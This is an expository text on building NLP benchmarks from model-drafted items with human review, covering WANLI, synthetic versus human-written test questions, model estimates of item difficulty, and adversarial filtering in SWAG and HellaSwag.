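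The estimate is only moderately accurate. Liu and colleagues tested it by holding 3,928 MultiNLI items out of RoBERTa's training and comparing their estimated variability with their variability in a model that had trained on them. The correlation was 0.53, where 1 would be a perfect match. People wrote these items, so the estimate may be more or less accurate for GPT-3's drafts.

The filter also had no way to screen out items that people would disagree about. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that low confidence is associated with disagreement among human annotators, and that variability adds little to predicting disagreement once confidence is known. But calculating an item's confidence requires a label, so the filter could not use it.

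### Review and yield

Two crowdworkers independently reviewed each remaining item. They could edit the premise and hypothesis before choosing a label, or discard the item. Liu and colleagues asked them to make only minimal changes that preserved the meaning. The researchers dropped an item if either worker discarded it. If the two workers chose different labels for the same text, the researchers picked one of the labels at random.

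| Stage | Items |
|---|---|
| Properly formatted drafts from GPT-3 | 372,404 |
| Left after removing copies and obvious failures | 287,241 |
| Half with the highest estimated max variability | 143,619 |
| Reviewed by two workers | 118,724 |
| Kept | 107,885 |

Most of the obvious failures were drafts whose hypothesis simply repeated the premise. There were 79,278 of these.

People's labels were essential, because probably close to a fifth of the dataset would have been mislabelled if Liu and colleagues had relied on the intended labels. The filter kept equal numbers of drafts intended as entailment, neutral and contradiction, but workers labelled only 15% of the finished items as contradictions. GPT-3 had trouble writing two sentences that contradict each other, perhaps because it had learned from mostly coherent text. Many failed contradictions still became useful items with a different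 label.

Generating the drafts cost $678. Workers earned $0.12 per review, so two reviews of every item came to about $28,500 before the marketplace's fees, or $0.26 for each item kept. That is less than half the cost per item that Kiela and colleagues estimated for MultiNLI or Adversarial NLI, though they may have counted costs differently.

### Freedom to revise

Only 3.54% of the finished items contain a revision. Most revisions were small, and about three-quarters left a sentence between one word shorter and two words longer. Some replaced an unclear pronoun or removed a repetition. One premise stated three times that something was well known, and a worker reduced this to a single clause.

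The figure is low partly because Liu and colleagues used a revision only when both workers had changed the item. They adopted this rule after pilots in which annotators who revised freely often brought back artefacts known from older inference datasets. Even in the main collection, where the instructions asked for small changes, many revisions made items much simpler and brought back artefacts. Liu and colleagues report these observations without figures.

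This finding does fit with the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which edited sentences had fewer artefacts than sentences written from scratch. Both findings suggest that people use their usual formulas more when they write more of the item themselves.

The pay also gave workers little reason to revise. Workers earned $0.12 a review and a median of $22.72 an hour, which works out to about one review every 19 seconds. That is enough time to read two sentences and choose a label, but rewriting one of them would have taken longer and lowered a worker's hourly pay.

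### WANLI as training data

Liu and colleagues trained separate copies of RoBERTa on MultiNLI and on WANLI, which is about a quarter the size of MultiNLI, and tested both on eight other datasets. They also trained a copy on the most ambiguous MultiNLI items, using as many items as WANLI contains. The table gives accuracy.

| Test | MultiNLI (393,000 items) | Most ambiguous part of MultiNLI (103,000) | WANLI (103,000) |
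|---|---|---|---|
| NLI Diagnostics (expert-made, many kinds of inference) | 68.5% | 65.0% | 72.7% |
| HANS (misleading word overlap) | 78.1% | 74.9% | 89.3% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 52.7% | 54.4% | 81.4% |
| Winograd NLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 56.1% | 62.3% | 67.3% |
| NQ-NLI (answers to questions, rewritten as statements) | 62.3% | 62.1% | 64.2% |
| Adversarial NLI | 32.4% | 32.7% | 41.1% |
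| FEVER-NLI (fact-checking) | 68.3% | 67.4% | 70.1% |
| BIG-Bench (four small sets on entailment) | 64.7% | 68.8% | 85.2% |

The model trained on WANLI did best on every test. The paper's appendix gives lower WANLI scores for QNLI and BIG-Bench, 76.8% and 75.4%, but these are still well above the scores in the other two columns. Training on the ambiguous part of MultiNLI did not work as well as training on WANLI, so the advantage can't come just from choosing good seeds.

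The gains carried over to T5, which had not been used to choose or filter the items. Training T5 on WANLI instead of MultiNLI raised its accuracy from 76.4% to 86.3% on HANS and from 30.6% to 38.2% on Adversarial NLI.

WANLI was also better general training data than Adversarial NLI, whose items people wrote to fool a live model. After training on Adversarial NLI, RoBERTa scored 80.6% on HANS and 65.7% on the diagnostic test, about 9 and 7 points lower than after training on WANLI. Adding WANLI to Adversarial NLI's training set raised accuracy on Adversarial NLI's own test from 55.2% to 56.6%, and on HANS from 80.6% to 88.6%.

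Adding MultiNLI to the WANLI training data, however, lowered the score on HANS from 89.3% to 82.0%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the many easy items in MultiNLI caused the drop. But a model trained only on WANLI scored 80.2% on MultiNLI, compared with 90.3% for one trained on MultiNLI. A project that needs accuracy on both MultiNLI and tests like HANS would have to combine the two datasets. RoBERTa trained on the combined data scored 89.9% on MultiNLI.

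These results don't show which part of the procedure caused the improvement. Liu and colleagues did not test any stage separately, because each variation would have meant paying for another large dataset. The labels alone might account for some of the improvement. Only 69 of the 300 people who took the qualification test passed it, and those hired worked from detailed guidelines and received individual feedback by email. The same people were never asked to write hypotheses from scratch, so the study can't separate the benefit of GPT-3's drafts from that of careful annotators.

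### Old and new artefacts

Liu and colleagues repeated the hypothesis-only test on WANLI and on a sample of MultiNLI of the same size. With equal numbers of each label, guessing gets 33.3% of the labels right. The fastText classifier got 41.6% right on WANLI and 49.6% on MultiNLI, so its lead over guessing was about half as large on WANLI.

However, a classifier that saw only the premise got 42.9% on WANLI. This could not happen in MultiNLI, where each premise appears once with each label. In WANLI, GPT-3 wrote a new premise for each item, so the premise can also contain clues to the label.

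Some of the words that predicted a label also changed. "Not" and "no" still predicted one, but so did words like "second" and "was", which have no obvious connection with any label. Liu and colleagues suspect that the prompts caused this, because GPT-3 saw different examples and a slightly different template for each label. A person checking the dataset would probably notice that "nobody" predicts a contradiction, but might not think to check "was".

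In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025), models wrote items from SNLI's instructions without human revision, and the items contained much stronger clues to their labels. Llama 2 used "someone" and "catch" so often in neutral hypotheses that either word revealed the label, and both words came from the neutral example in the prompt. The wording of a single prompt can spread through an entire dataset. WANLI may have avoided this because its drafts came from tens of thousands of prompts, each with a different group of examples.

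The drafts were less varied than MultiNLI in the places they mentioned, even though the examples given to GPT-3 all came from MultiNLI. Europe and North America accounted for 79% of place references in WANLI and 71% in MultiNLI. The United States alone accounted for 46% and 26%, respectively.

### WANLI as a test set

Liu and colleagues randomly set aside 5,000 items as a test set. The RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI scored 64.6% on them, compared with 90.3% on MultiNLI and 32.4% on Adversarial NLI, where it did no better than guessing. A model that always chose "neutral" would score 48% on the WANLI test set.

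A RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI scored 64.6% on WANLI, but this score makes WANLI look harder than it is, because the filter kept the drafts on which the same kind of model, with the same training, had been least consistent. T5, which was not used as a filter, scored 61.7%, so the items are difficult for at least one other model. But Liu and colleagues used a small version of T5 and don't report its score on MultiNLI, so we can't tell how much harder WANLI was for it than MultiNLI.

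Disputed labels account for some of the difficulty. When both workers labelled an item without revising it, their agreement, measured with Cohen's kappa, was 0.60. Kappa subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both workers used the three labels in the same proportions as the finished dataset, they would agree by chance on about 39% of items. A kappa of 0.60 then means that they agreed on about 76% and disagreed on 24%. The official answer to each disputed item is one of the two workers' labels, picked at random. Even a model that always gave one of those two labels would match the official answer on only about half of these items, and so would lose about 12 points. By this rough estimate, noise could account for a third of the 35 points that the MultiNLI-trained model lost.

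A third reviewer might not have helped, since two of the researchers separately labelled 80 of the disputed items and agreed on only 49%. In one disputed item, the premise says that violent crime has dropped by almost half, and the hypothesis says that it has not dropped by half. One worker chose entailment and the other contradiction, and both labels are reasonable. Liu and colleagues kept such items because either label could teach a model something. That is a better reason to keep them in the training data than in the test, where a reasonable answer can be marked wrong.

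The random split must also have put items from the same seed in both the training data and the test, because the 107,885 items came from 57,825 seeds. Training on items closely related to test items may have helped RoBERTa reach 75.4% on the test after training on WANLI. Liu and colleagues do not report how well people do on the test, so the gap between people and models is unknown.

### Turning disagreement into a task

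To create examples for the later AmbiEnt dataset, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) started with WANLI items on which the two workers had disagreed. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* describes how they found four neighbours for each item and had a newer version of GPT-3 write similar pairs. They then used a WANLI-trained model to select the drafts for which more than one label seemed possible.

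The reviewers were 37 linguistics students. They could give an item several labels, but then had to rewrite the ambiguous sentence once for each label so that only one reading remained. For example, "John and Anna are married" contradicts the claim that they are not a couple if it means they are married to each other, but the label is neutral if it means each is married to someone else. Two students annotated each item, and one of the researchers combined their answers. Of 2,616 generated items, 1,503 remained, and the researchers added 142 that they had written or collected themselves.

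Nine crowdworkers then gave each ambiguous item the usual single label. Their agreement was only 0.12 on a scale similar to Cohen's kappa, but it rose to 0.67 when they labelled the rewritten versions. Most of the disagreement on these items therefore came from ambiguity in the sentences rather than from careless work.

This doesn't show how many of WANLI's disagreements come from ambiguity, because the researchers selected items for ambiguity. Even then, only 35% of the items in the finished dataset had more than one label. The method is also expensive, since each item needed two trained linguists and usually a third expert, while WANLI used two crowdworkers per item.

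Another option is to have many people label each item and treat the spread of their labels as the correct answer. ChaosNLI provides 100 human labels for each of more than 4,500 existing inference items. Madaan and colleagues compared these labels with models' probabilities and found that larger models came closer to the human spread than smaller ones.

### Model drafts and expert reviewers before WANLI

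Tekiroğlu, Chung and Guerini (2020) had already tried this division of labour on longer texts in *Generating Counter Narratives against Online Hate Speech*. The texts were counter-narratives, which are calm, factual replies to hateful posts. They trained GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, on replies by staff of anti-hate organisations, and it then wrote new pairs of posts and replies. Five experts accepted, edited or discarded the drafts. In some versions, non-experts or a classifier filtered the drafts first.

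| First filter | Drafts passed on | Expert time per finished pair | Non-expert time per pair | Repetition rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drafts; experts write everything | – | 480 s | – | 2.7 |
| None | 100% | 76 s | – | 3.6 |
| Non-experts, lenient | 33% | 72 s | 215 s | 4.3 |
| Classifier | 40% | 68 s | – | 4.5 |
| Non-experts, strict | 10% | 49 s | 703 s | 5.7 |

The drafts saved experts a lot of time, although the 480 seconds for unaided writing come from an earlier project. Filtering saved experts a little more time, but with the strict filter, experts and non-experts together spent about 750 seconds on each pair, more than experts had needed to write one from scratch.

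The repetition rate, which measures how many word sequences occur more than once, also rose as the filter became stricter. Non-experts found it easiest to agree on generic replies such as "This is not true," which fit almost any post. Filtering drafts by reviewer agreement will therefore favour bland ones. WANLI's filter used a model's uncertainty instead, which avoided this problem but let in more disputed items.

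In a follow-up, *Human-in-the-Loop for Data Collection*, Fanton, Bonaldi and colleagues (2021) retrained GPT-2 on the edited pairs after each round. They started with 880 pairs written by experts and had three trained interns review the drafts. Between the first and fourth rounds, the share of drafts that reviewers accepted unchanged rose from 1.5% to 10.9%, and the share they accepted after editing rose from 35.8% to 50.1%. Reviewers also made fewer changes to each draft.

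By those measures the drafts were improving, but the collection became more repetitive and each round added less that was new. Some targets of hate speech came to dominate while others almost disappeared. The reviewers said the drafts they left unedited were short and somewhat stereotyped. Reviewers may therefore edit less because the model has settled into a formula they accept. Fanton and colleagues responded by varying the model's input in later rounds, for instance by specifying which group the post should target. WANLI avoided this kind of feedback because the examples shown to GPT-3 all came from MultiNLI and GPT-3 was never trained on its own drafts.

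Reviewers had to do far more editing for *SynthBio* (Yuan, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2021), a test of writing biographies from lists of facts. A model invented fictional people, with a list of facts and three draft biographies for most of them. Reviewers discarded 43% of the biographies and edited 97% of those they kept. They spent an average of about four minutes on each one. The average biography shrank from 234 words to 112, largely because reviewers had to delete anything not in the list of facts.

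WANLI's 3.54% is lower because its reviewers can correct the label instead of the text. If GPT-3 fails to write the contradiction it was asked for, a WANLI reviewer can label the example "neutral", whereas a SynthBio reviewer who finds an invented prize in a biography has to change the text. The share of drafts that people edit therefore depends heavily on the task and is a poor measure of how good the model is.

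The editing improved accuracy. Separate raters gave SynthBio's biographies an average of 3.75 out of 4 for sticking to the facts, compared with 2.5 for WikiBio, an older dataset taken from Wikipedia. But reviewers missed patterns that only show up across many biographies. Western institutions and awards were overrepresented, and one Korean character had served in the US military. Any one of these details is possible, so someone checking one biography at a time has little reason to change it.

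### Later uses of drafting and review

By 2026, model drafting with human review was a standard option in annotation software. In the tool from Khattab and colleagues, a project can leave a field to the annotator or have a model draft it, either from a fixed prompt or using what the annotator has already entered. The annotator can edit the model's drafts.

In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) gradually replaced human-made training items with synthetic ones in eight fact-checking and question-answering datasets. Replacing up to 90% of the items did little harm to performance, but replacing the last 10% caused a steep drop. Adding as few as 125 human-made items improved models trained only on synthetic data. By contrast, adding MultiNLI's human-written items to WANLI made most scores worse. But WANLI was never purely synthetic, because people had labelled every item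 and written the examples on which every draft was based.

*IndiMathBench* (Biyani, Kirtania and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to much harder material. It translates 312 problems from Indian mathematics olympiads into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. For each problem, twelve models each drafted a translation and used Lean's error messages to correct it, for up to six rounds. GPT-5 then compared the drafts and pointed out mistakes and missing conditions. A human expert chose, combined or edited the drafts, and a second expert checked the result.

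Lean can check whether a statement follows the rules of the language, but not whether it matches the original problem. At least one model produced a valid statement for 95.3% of the problems, yet many drafts left out important details, and most needed some editing. A missing condition could make a problem trivial or impossible without causing an error in Lean.

Biyani and colleagues also timed one expert on three sets of 12 problems. The expert averaged about 14 minutes per problem without prepared drafts and under nine minutes with them, whether or not the expert also saw GPT-5's comparison. This is weak evidence, since one person did all the work and each condition used different problems. The expert could use any AI assistant throughout, so the 14 minutes do not measure unaided work.

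## Tests written by models alone compared with tests written by people

WANLI had no comparison set written by GPT-3 alone. To find out what people add, researchers have to compare items that a model wrote alone with items that people wrote under the same rules.

*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) makes this comparison for two reading tests, DROP and CondaQA. DROP tests counting and arithmetic, and CondaQA tests understanding of what a negated statement implies. In one CondaQA passage, a fire destroys nearly all of a man's possessions "with the exception of" a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could use the guitar afterwards.

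CondaQA pairs each question with the original passage and three edited versions. A paraphrase edit rewords the negation, a scope edit changes what is negated, and an affirmative edit removes the negation. A model that answers correctly for all four passages probably hasn't just guessed. DROP has compositional edits, which add a step to the question.

### Generating the questions

Gill and colleagues generated questions with the April 2024 version of GPT-4-Turbo. They first prompted it with the instructions given to the original crowdworkers, but these made poor prompts. At best, 25% of the resulting CondaQA questions were valid in a sample of 16. The researchers then wrote new prompts and had the model produce eight questions for each passage. They used further calls to the model to check these questions against the rules, and kept the first one that passed every check. One check for DROP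 rejected questions that needed outside knowledge of a sport.

In a final sample of more than 100 questions per dataset, one of the researchers judged 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid. The share of edits judged valid ranged from 65.0% for DROP's compositional edits to 98.2% for CondaQA's affirmative edits. Listing the kinds of reasoning to aim for in the prompt raised validity from 43.8% to 75.0% on DROP but lowered it from 81.2% to 37.5% on CondaQA.

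The model wrote the questions, but people still had to check them and supply the answer key. A researcher removed the invalid questions, and online workers answered the rest at a total cost of $1,744. A question stayed only if at least two of three workers agreed on its answer, which left 59 questions for CondaQA and 66 for DROP.

### Which version researchers preferred

Gill and colleagues asked 16 language-processing researchers and doctoral students to imagine they were building a benchmark and to compare pairs of questions or edits, one model-generated and one human-written. For each pair, they chose the one that better met the guidelines. They preferred the generated CondaQA question in 35.5% of pairs and the human one in 32.3%, and called the rest ties. For DROP questions, the figures were 25.0% and 18.8%. They favored the generated version by the widest margin for CondaQA's paraphrase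 edits (32.3% to 19.3%), but preferred the human version for DROP's compositional edits (34.4% to 18.8%).

This preference is weak. It looks stronger in a second analysis, where the generated CondaQA questions were preferred by 53.3% to 20.0%. But that analysis excludes generated questions that either the participant or the researcher had judged invalid, and it doesn't filter the human-written questions in the same way. Even so, the participants gave little sign that the generated items were inferior.

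### How models scored

Gill and colleagues then ran seven models on both versions, five times each. The table gives average scores in per cent. "All four" is the share of CondaQA questions that a model answered correctly for all four passages.

| Model | CondaQA accuracy: human | Generated | All four: human | Generated | DROP F1: human | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 73.9 | 79.7 | 40.5 | 44.5 | 61.7 | 83.0 |
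| GPT-4o | 70.5 | 78.3 | 32.6 | 50.9 | 62.8 | 83.9 |
| o3-mini | 68.5 | 83.4 | 40.5 | 47.3 | 75.2 | 92.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.5 | 80.3 | 41.9 | 44.1 | 73.2 | 90.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.2 | 81.7 | 54.0 | 39.5 | 71.9 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.4 | 81.4 | 53.0 | 40.9 | 52.8 | 75.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.5 | 78.3 | 40.9 | 44.5 | 57.1 | 77.9 |

The generated questions were easier for nearly every model. Average accuracy rose by about 9 points on CondaQA, and average F1 rose by about 20 points on DROP. These gains can't come mainly from the generator doing better on questions in its own style, because models from other companies scored higher too. Their scores rose by 17 to 22 points on DROP, compared with 21 for GPT-4-Turbo. On CondaQA, all of them except Llama gained more than GPT-4-Turbo.

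Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 were exceptions on the edited passages. When Gill and colleagues counted only questions that a model answered correctly for both the original passage and its affirmative edit, Gemini scored 59.6% on the human version and 53.1% on the generated one, while Llama scored 68.6% and 60.0%. The researchers looked through the answers and found no pattern that would explain these differences.

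The models' ranking also changed on CondaQA, where o3-mini rose from sixth place to first in accuracy. On the stricter measure, GPT-4o went from last to first and Gemini from first to last. But only 44 generated questions had four usable passages, and first and last place were about five questions apart on these, so the changes in ranking could partly be chance. On DROP, where the models' scores were further apart, only Claude and Gemini swapped places.

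The DROP gap, however, overstates how easy the generated questions were. DROP's original writers had to write questions that the BiDAF model got wrong, a requirement GPT-4-Turbo did not have. Gill and colleagues could also use only the human questions that already had a compositional edit, and these were unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 62.8% on them but 83.1% on 1,000 ordinary DROP questions, almost the same as its 83.9% on the generated ones. CondaQA is the fairer comparison because its writers did not have to make a model fail, and the sampled questions were about as hard as the full dataset.

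### Why the generated questions were easier

Gill and colleagues think GPT-4-Turbo followed the guidelines too closely. People interpret a rule such as "change what is negated" more loosely and add complications. These can make an item harder, even though they look like flaws next to a tidy generated version. The human-written CondaQA questions averaged 27 words, and the generated ones averaged 18.

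One DROP passage describes an American football game. The human question asks how many more yards the last touchdown was than the first, so the reader has to find both and subtract. GPT-4-Turbo asked how many touchdowns Kevin Smith scored, and the passage nearly states the answer by calling one of them "his second of the game". For another game, the generated question is harder because it asks for the difference between two field goals, while the human question asks only for the longest.

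Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts may have made the generated questions simple, because the prompts split the writing into small steps and filtered out anything doubtful. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it by generating questions under looser rules. The clean-up may also have raised models' scores on the generated questions relative to the human ones, because workers had to agree on the answer to each generated question, while the human questions kept their published answers. If more of the human questions were ambiguous, models would have lost marks on them for reasons other than difficulty. Human scores on the generated questions would help to settle this, but Gill and colleagues report human scores only for the original datasets.

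The study also did not test generated questions that people had revised. Its results suggest that questions written by a model alone lack something, but they do not show whether human editing could add it.

GPT-4-Turbo is much weaker than the models of 2026, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with a newer model. A better model would probably produce fewer invalid questions. Its questions might also be harder, depending partly on whether it can tell a hard question from an easy one.

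### Models as judges of difficulty

A model asked for two easy, two medium and two hard questions will produce six questions with those labels. *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (An and Wang, 2026) compared such labels with the results of 54 data science students. Two small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, wrote 378 multiple-choice questions, and the students answered 311 of them in class.

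The difficulty labels had almost nothing to do with how many students got a question wrong. The rank correlation, which compares the order of two lists, was only 0.06. The labels instead tracked the form of the questions. Those labeled "hard" were longer, had longer answer options and contained more numbers, yet questions with longer options were slightly easier for the students. This comparison was not very sensitive, because about 70% of the questions were so easy that nobody got them wrong, which left little variation for any label to predict.

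*Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) used items with a better spread of difficulty. The 1,443 reading and writing items came from a college admissions test and were already classed as easy, medium or hard. The paper compared models on 217 of them. GPT-4.1 did best, with 61.8% of its labels correct. GPT-5 labelled none of the 65 hard items as hard, and GPT-5.4 labelled only three as hard. Both labelled most of the hard items as easy.

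GPT-5 labelled 49.8% of the items correctly with the least reasoning and 39.6% with the most. In a separate run on 1,338 items, telling it to respond as a weak student raised its accuracy from 37.7% to 49.0%. Wang and colleagues suspect a "curse of knowledge", in which a model that answers everything easily cannot predict what a student would find hard. BERT-style models trained on items with known difficulty did about as well as GPT-4.1 or slightly better, which suggests the text contains some information that GPT-5 was not using.

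The newest models are better at ranking questions by difficulty than at placing them on a scale. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) had models rate difficulty from 0 to 100 for questions from two American medical licensing exams. Claude Opus 5's ratings had rank correlations of 0.44 and 0.49 with actual difficulty, compared with about 0.25 for the winner of a 2024 competition on the first exam. But GPT-5.6 Sol never rated a question above 68 on one exam or 58 on the other, although the scale was meant to show where each question ranked among all the others.

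Xiong and colleagues also gave Claude several hundred questions with their real difficulty and asked it to work out what made them hard. Claude pointed to misleading clues, several defensible options and facts that nobody could work out from the case, and did not treat length as a major cause. In one question, the candidate must pick the condition in a patient's history that rules out a copper contraceptive coil. The answer is Wilson disease, a disorder of copper metabolism, and a candidate who has never learned the connection may well choose a more familiar risk. When models received these findings as a guide, they used more of the difficulty scale, but all five commercial models became worse at ranking the questions.

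Models do not always underestimate how hard questions are. In *QuantumBench* (2025), a version of GPT-5 rated physics questions as harder than human experts did. *QuantumBench* did not compare the ratings with anyone's test results, so the experts may have underestimated the difficulty because of their own curse of knowledge.

### Difficulty for people and for models

All of this evidence is about how hard questions are for people. A benchmark for language models needs questions that models get wrong, which are often not the ones people find hard. The copper question is hard for a candidate who has not learned one fact, but a model trained on most of the medical literature may answer it easily. When GPT-5 rates an exam question as easy, the question may be easy for GPT-5 but still hard for students.

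*Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with people on Japanese quiz questions. Relative to people, models had more trouble with answers that have no Wikipedia entry of their own and with answers that are numbers. Quiz writers could therefore use those two kinds of answers to make questions harder for models, but they would learn little about what is hard for models from human players' scores.

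### Questions that miss their own answer

A generated question can also fail because its answer is wrong. In *Reverse Question Answering*, Balepur, Gu and colleagues (2024) asked 16 models to write questions that fit given answers. When asked for a question whose answer is 488, GPT-4 wrote "What is the sum of the first eight prime numbers?" The sum is 77, and GPT-4 gave that answer when it received its own question in a new conversation.

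The researchers had models write questions to fit 3,443 given answers, which were numbers, names or other facts. They also tested how well the models answered questions. When the answer was a name or other fact, models were slightly better at writing questions than at answering them in 31 of 32 comparisons, but they were much worse at writing when the answer was a number. For whole numbers between 100 and 999, some models were more than 80 percentage points less accurate at writing questions than at answering them.

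Not all of Claude 3 Opus's faulty questions came from a lack of knowledge, since it answered 33% of them correctly. For example, given the answer "127 countries", it asked how many members of the United Nations have no veto in the Security Council. When it then answered the question, it correctly subtracted the five countries with a veto from 193 and got 188.

Balepur and colleagues examined questions from three of the stronger models. The valid ones usually needed a single calculation or a well-known fact, such as the number of days in a leap year, while the faulty ones often combined several steps. A filter that removes faulty questions will therefore leave mostly simple ones. This could partly explain why heavily filtered questions like GPT-4-Turbo's are easy, although Gill and colleagues did not set the answers in advance.

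The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-4o was already much more consistent than the rest. For numerical questions, Balepur and colleagues recommend that a person first write the question and the model then calculate the answer, so that neither has to find a question that leads to a particular number.

### Models that set questions for each other

In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) had eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, each write and answer one question in each of 44 fields of mathematics. The other seven models could challenge the question as unclear or the answer as wrong. If any challenge succeeded, the question was rejected, and the writer had up to five tries to produce one that passed.

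The other models then tried to answer the surviving questions, and the writer looked for mistakes in their work. A panel of uninvolved models judged each alleged mistake. When the panel was not unanimous, people with postgraduate training decided, but they had to assess only the disputed point, not the whole solution.

The four strongest models produced a valid question in every field, while GPT-3.5 managed it in only 8 of the 44. Answers to valid questions failed in 35% of 1,897 attempts, including those by the weaker models. Marro and colleagues used these results to estimate two skills for each model:

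P(the answer survives) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*β* − *α* − *δ*))

Here *β* is the answering model's strength, *α* is how hard the writer's questions usually are, and *δ* is how much harder or easier this question is than the writer's average. The model has a 50% chance of answering correctly if *β* equals *α* + *δ*, and about a 73% chance if *β* is one unit higher.

Models that were good at answering questions also tended to be good at setting them, with a rank correlation of 0.69. However, Llama 4 Maverick ranked higher at answering than at setting, while GPT-4o ranked higher at setting. The correlation is a rough estimate because it covers only eight models, and *α* also depends on how well the writer spots other models' mistakes. Still, the result suggests that the best available solver may not be the best question writer.

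The contest included no questions written by people. Some of the published examples are close to standard textbook exercises, such as finding the singular points and genus of a given curve, so it is unclear whether a mathematician would have set harder questions.

### Searching for hard questions

A project can also generate many questions and measure which ones other models get wrong, instead of relying on a model's estimate of their difficulty. *AutoBencher* (2024) describes a system that does this. Its datasets were 22% more difficult for models than existing ones made by people, which conflicts with Gill's result. The system uses earlier results to decide what to ask about next, but its questions were harder than the human ones even without that step, probably because it still chose the final set by measured difficulty.

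The AutoBencher datasets also ranked models differently from existing tests. AutoBencher's makers counted this as a success because they wanted tests that reveal something new. Gill and colleagues considered a changed ranking a defect because they were asking whether generated questions could replace an existing test. They also kept the passages and the writing rules the same, while AutoBencher could look for material that models handle badly.

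Kumaran, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *HARDEN*, show how much the search itself contributes. They started with 200 existing items from each of three tests, on financial reports, medical research and contracts. Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote each item to make it harder without changing the correct answer:

1. Claude studies the items and lists eight to eleven ways to make this kind of item harder.
2. It writes 11 new versions of an item, each using one of these methods.
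3. A language model checks three times whether each version still supports the original answer, and three times whether it is realistic. The majority decides.
4. The model under test, a version of Qwen3.5, answers each remaining version ten times.
5. The version with the lowest accuracy becomes the starting point for the next round. Versions that the model never gets right do not count, since they may be broken.

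After four rounds, accuracy fell by an average of 16.1% on the financial test, 36.3% on the medical one and 15.6% on the contracts. For comparison, Kumaran and colleagues asked Claude to rewrite each item once, with five difficult items as examples, and accuracy changed by −1.4%, +3.9% and −0.3% respectively. Searching made 52.4% of the items harder, compared with 12.7% for a single rewrite.

This experiment is the closest thing to an update of Gill's result for a 2026 generator. Even a much stronger model, told to make items difficult, mostly failed when it had one attempt and no feedback. It succeeded when it could see which attempts the other model got wrong, the same information that writers get from a live opponent. But people wrote the original items, so the experiment does not show what Claude would have produced from scratch.

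The drop may also partly depend on the setup. Qwen3.5 answered with its reasoning mode switched off, and Kumaran and colleagues did not test whether the new versions were hard for any other model. Unless the final scores come from fresh answers, part of the drop may also be due to chance, because choosing the lowest score among dozens of versions favours those that Qwen3.5 happened to miss, as with the lucky wins in AdversarialQA.

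The human check on correctness was inconclusive. Participants reviewed 40 rewritten items, half of which the automatic check had rejected for no longer supporting the answer, and accepted 39. Either the automatic check was too strict or the participants missed real errors. The automatic check later agreed with the researchers 85.7% of the time on 21 financial items, but that sample is too small to show which explanation is right.

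A simpler method is to generate many questions and keep the hardest. For *ActuBench* (2026), a test of actuarial reasoning, a group of models generated 200 multiple-choice questions, and the researchers kept the 100 that the evaluated models most often got wrong. They had already dropped questions on terminology and consistency because leading models solved nearly all of them. Asking for a hard type of question evidently helped, but the researchers still needed the models' scores to make the final selection.

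Any search for questions that models get wrong will also collect broken questions. *MMGist* (2026) tested 12 models on 23,250 existing questions about images and found 695 that no model answered correctly. People inspected these and found that 27.8% were defective, for instance because the official answer was wrong or the question had several reasonable answers.

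## Removing the items a model can already answer

Adversarial filtering makes a test harder without anyone writing a harder question. Researchers start with a pool of finished items and repeat a short loop:

1. Split the pool at random and train a filter model on one part.
2. Run the filter model on the other part.
3. Remove or replace whatever it finds easy.
4. Split the pool again and repeat, until the filter does little better than guessing or few easy items remain.

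The filter must answer items it hasn't trained on, because it could answer the others from memory. If it gets a new item right, that item must share some pattern with its training data. The loop removes the item whether that pattern is an annotation artefact or part of the skill that the test should measure.

### SWAG and HellaSwag

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method with 113,000 multiple-choice items about everyday scenes. Each item gives a video caption and the beginning of the next one, and the model chooses among four endings. In one item, a woman on a stage takes a seat at a piano. The right ending is that she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". In one wrong ending, she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll.

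People who write wrong answers leave artefacts, so the researchers had a language model write 1,023 wrong endings for each context. The software kept nine of them at a time. In each round, the researchers trained the filter on 80% of the contexts and ran it on the remaining 20%. A wrong ending counted as easy if the filter scored the true ending higher. For each context, the software replaced two easy endings with others that the filter scored higher than the ones they replaced.

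The filter combined four small models that used only features of style, such as length and word choice. Its accuracy started at about 60% and fell almost to chance. Crowdworkers then compared the true ending with five of the machine-written endings that remained, because an ending can also get past the filter by being a good answer. They rated a third of the machine-written endings as likely. On the finished test, people scored 88% and models at the time scored below 60%.

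BERT scored over 86% on SWAG before the end of 2018. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated how. When they trained and tested BERT on the endings without the captions, it still scored 74.8%. When they kept the captions but shuffled the words in each ending, it lost less than 10 points. BERT had mostly learned to recognise machine-written text, using clues that SWAG's small filter models had missed.

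SWAG needed a stronger generator, not just a better filter. With BERT as the filter, accuracy on endings from SWAG's original generator levelled off at about 75%, because the pool did not contain enough convincing endings. When GPT, a stronger generator, wrote the endings, accuracy fell below 30%.

The researchers therefore built HellaSwag with GPT as the generator and BERT-Large as the filter, and added passages from WikiHow, a site of how-to articles. After filtering, BERT picked the right WikiHow ending about 35% of the time when the endings were one sentence long, 40% when they were two and 50% when they were three. But people need some text to notice that an ending makes no sense, so the researchers compromised on two sentences.

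| | SWAG | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Published | August 2018 | May 2019 |
| Filter | Four small models of style | BERT-Large |
| People | 88% | 95.6% |
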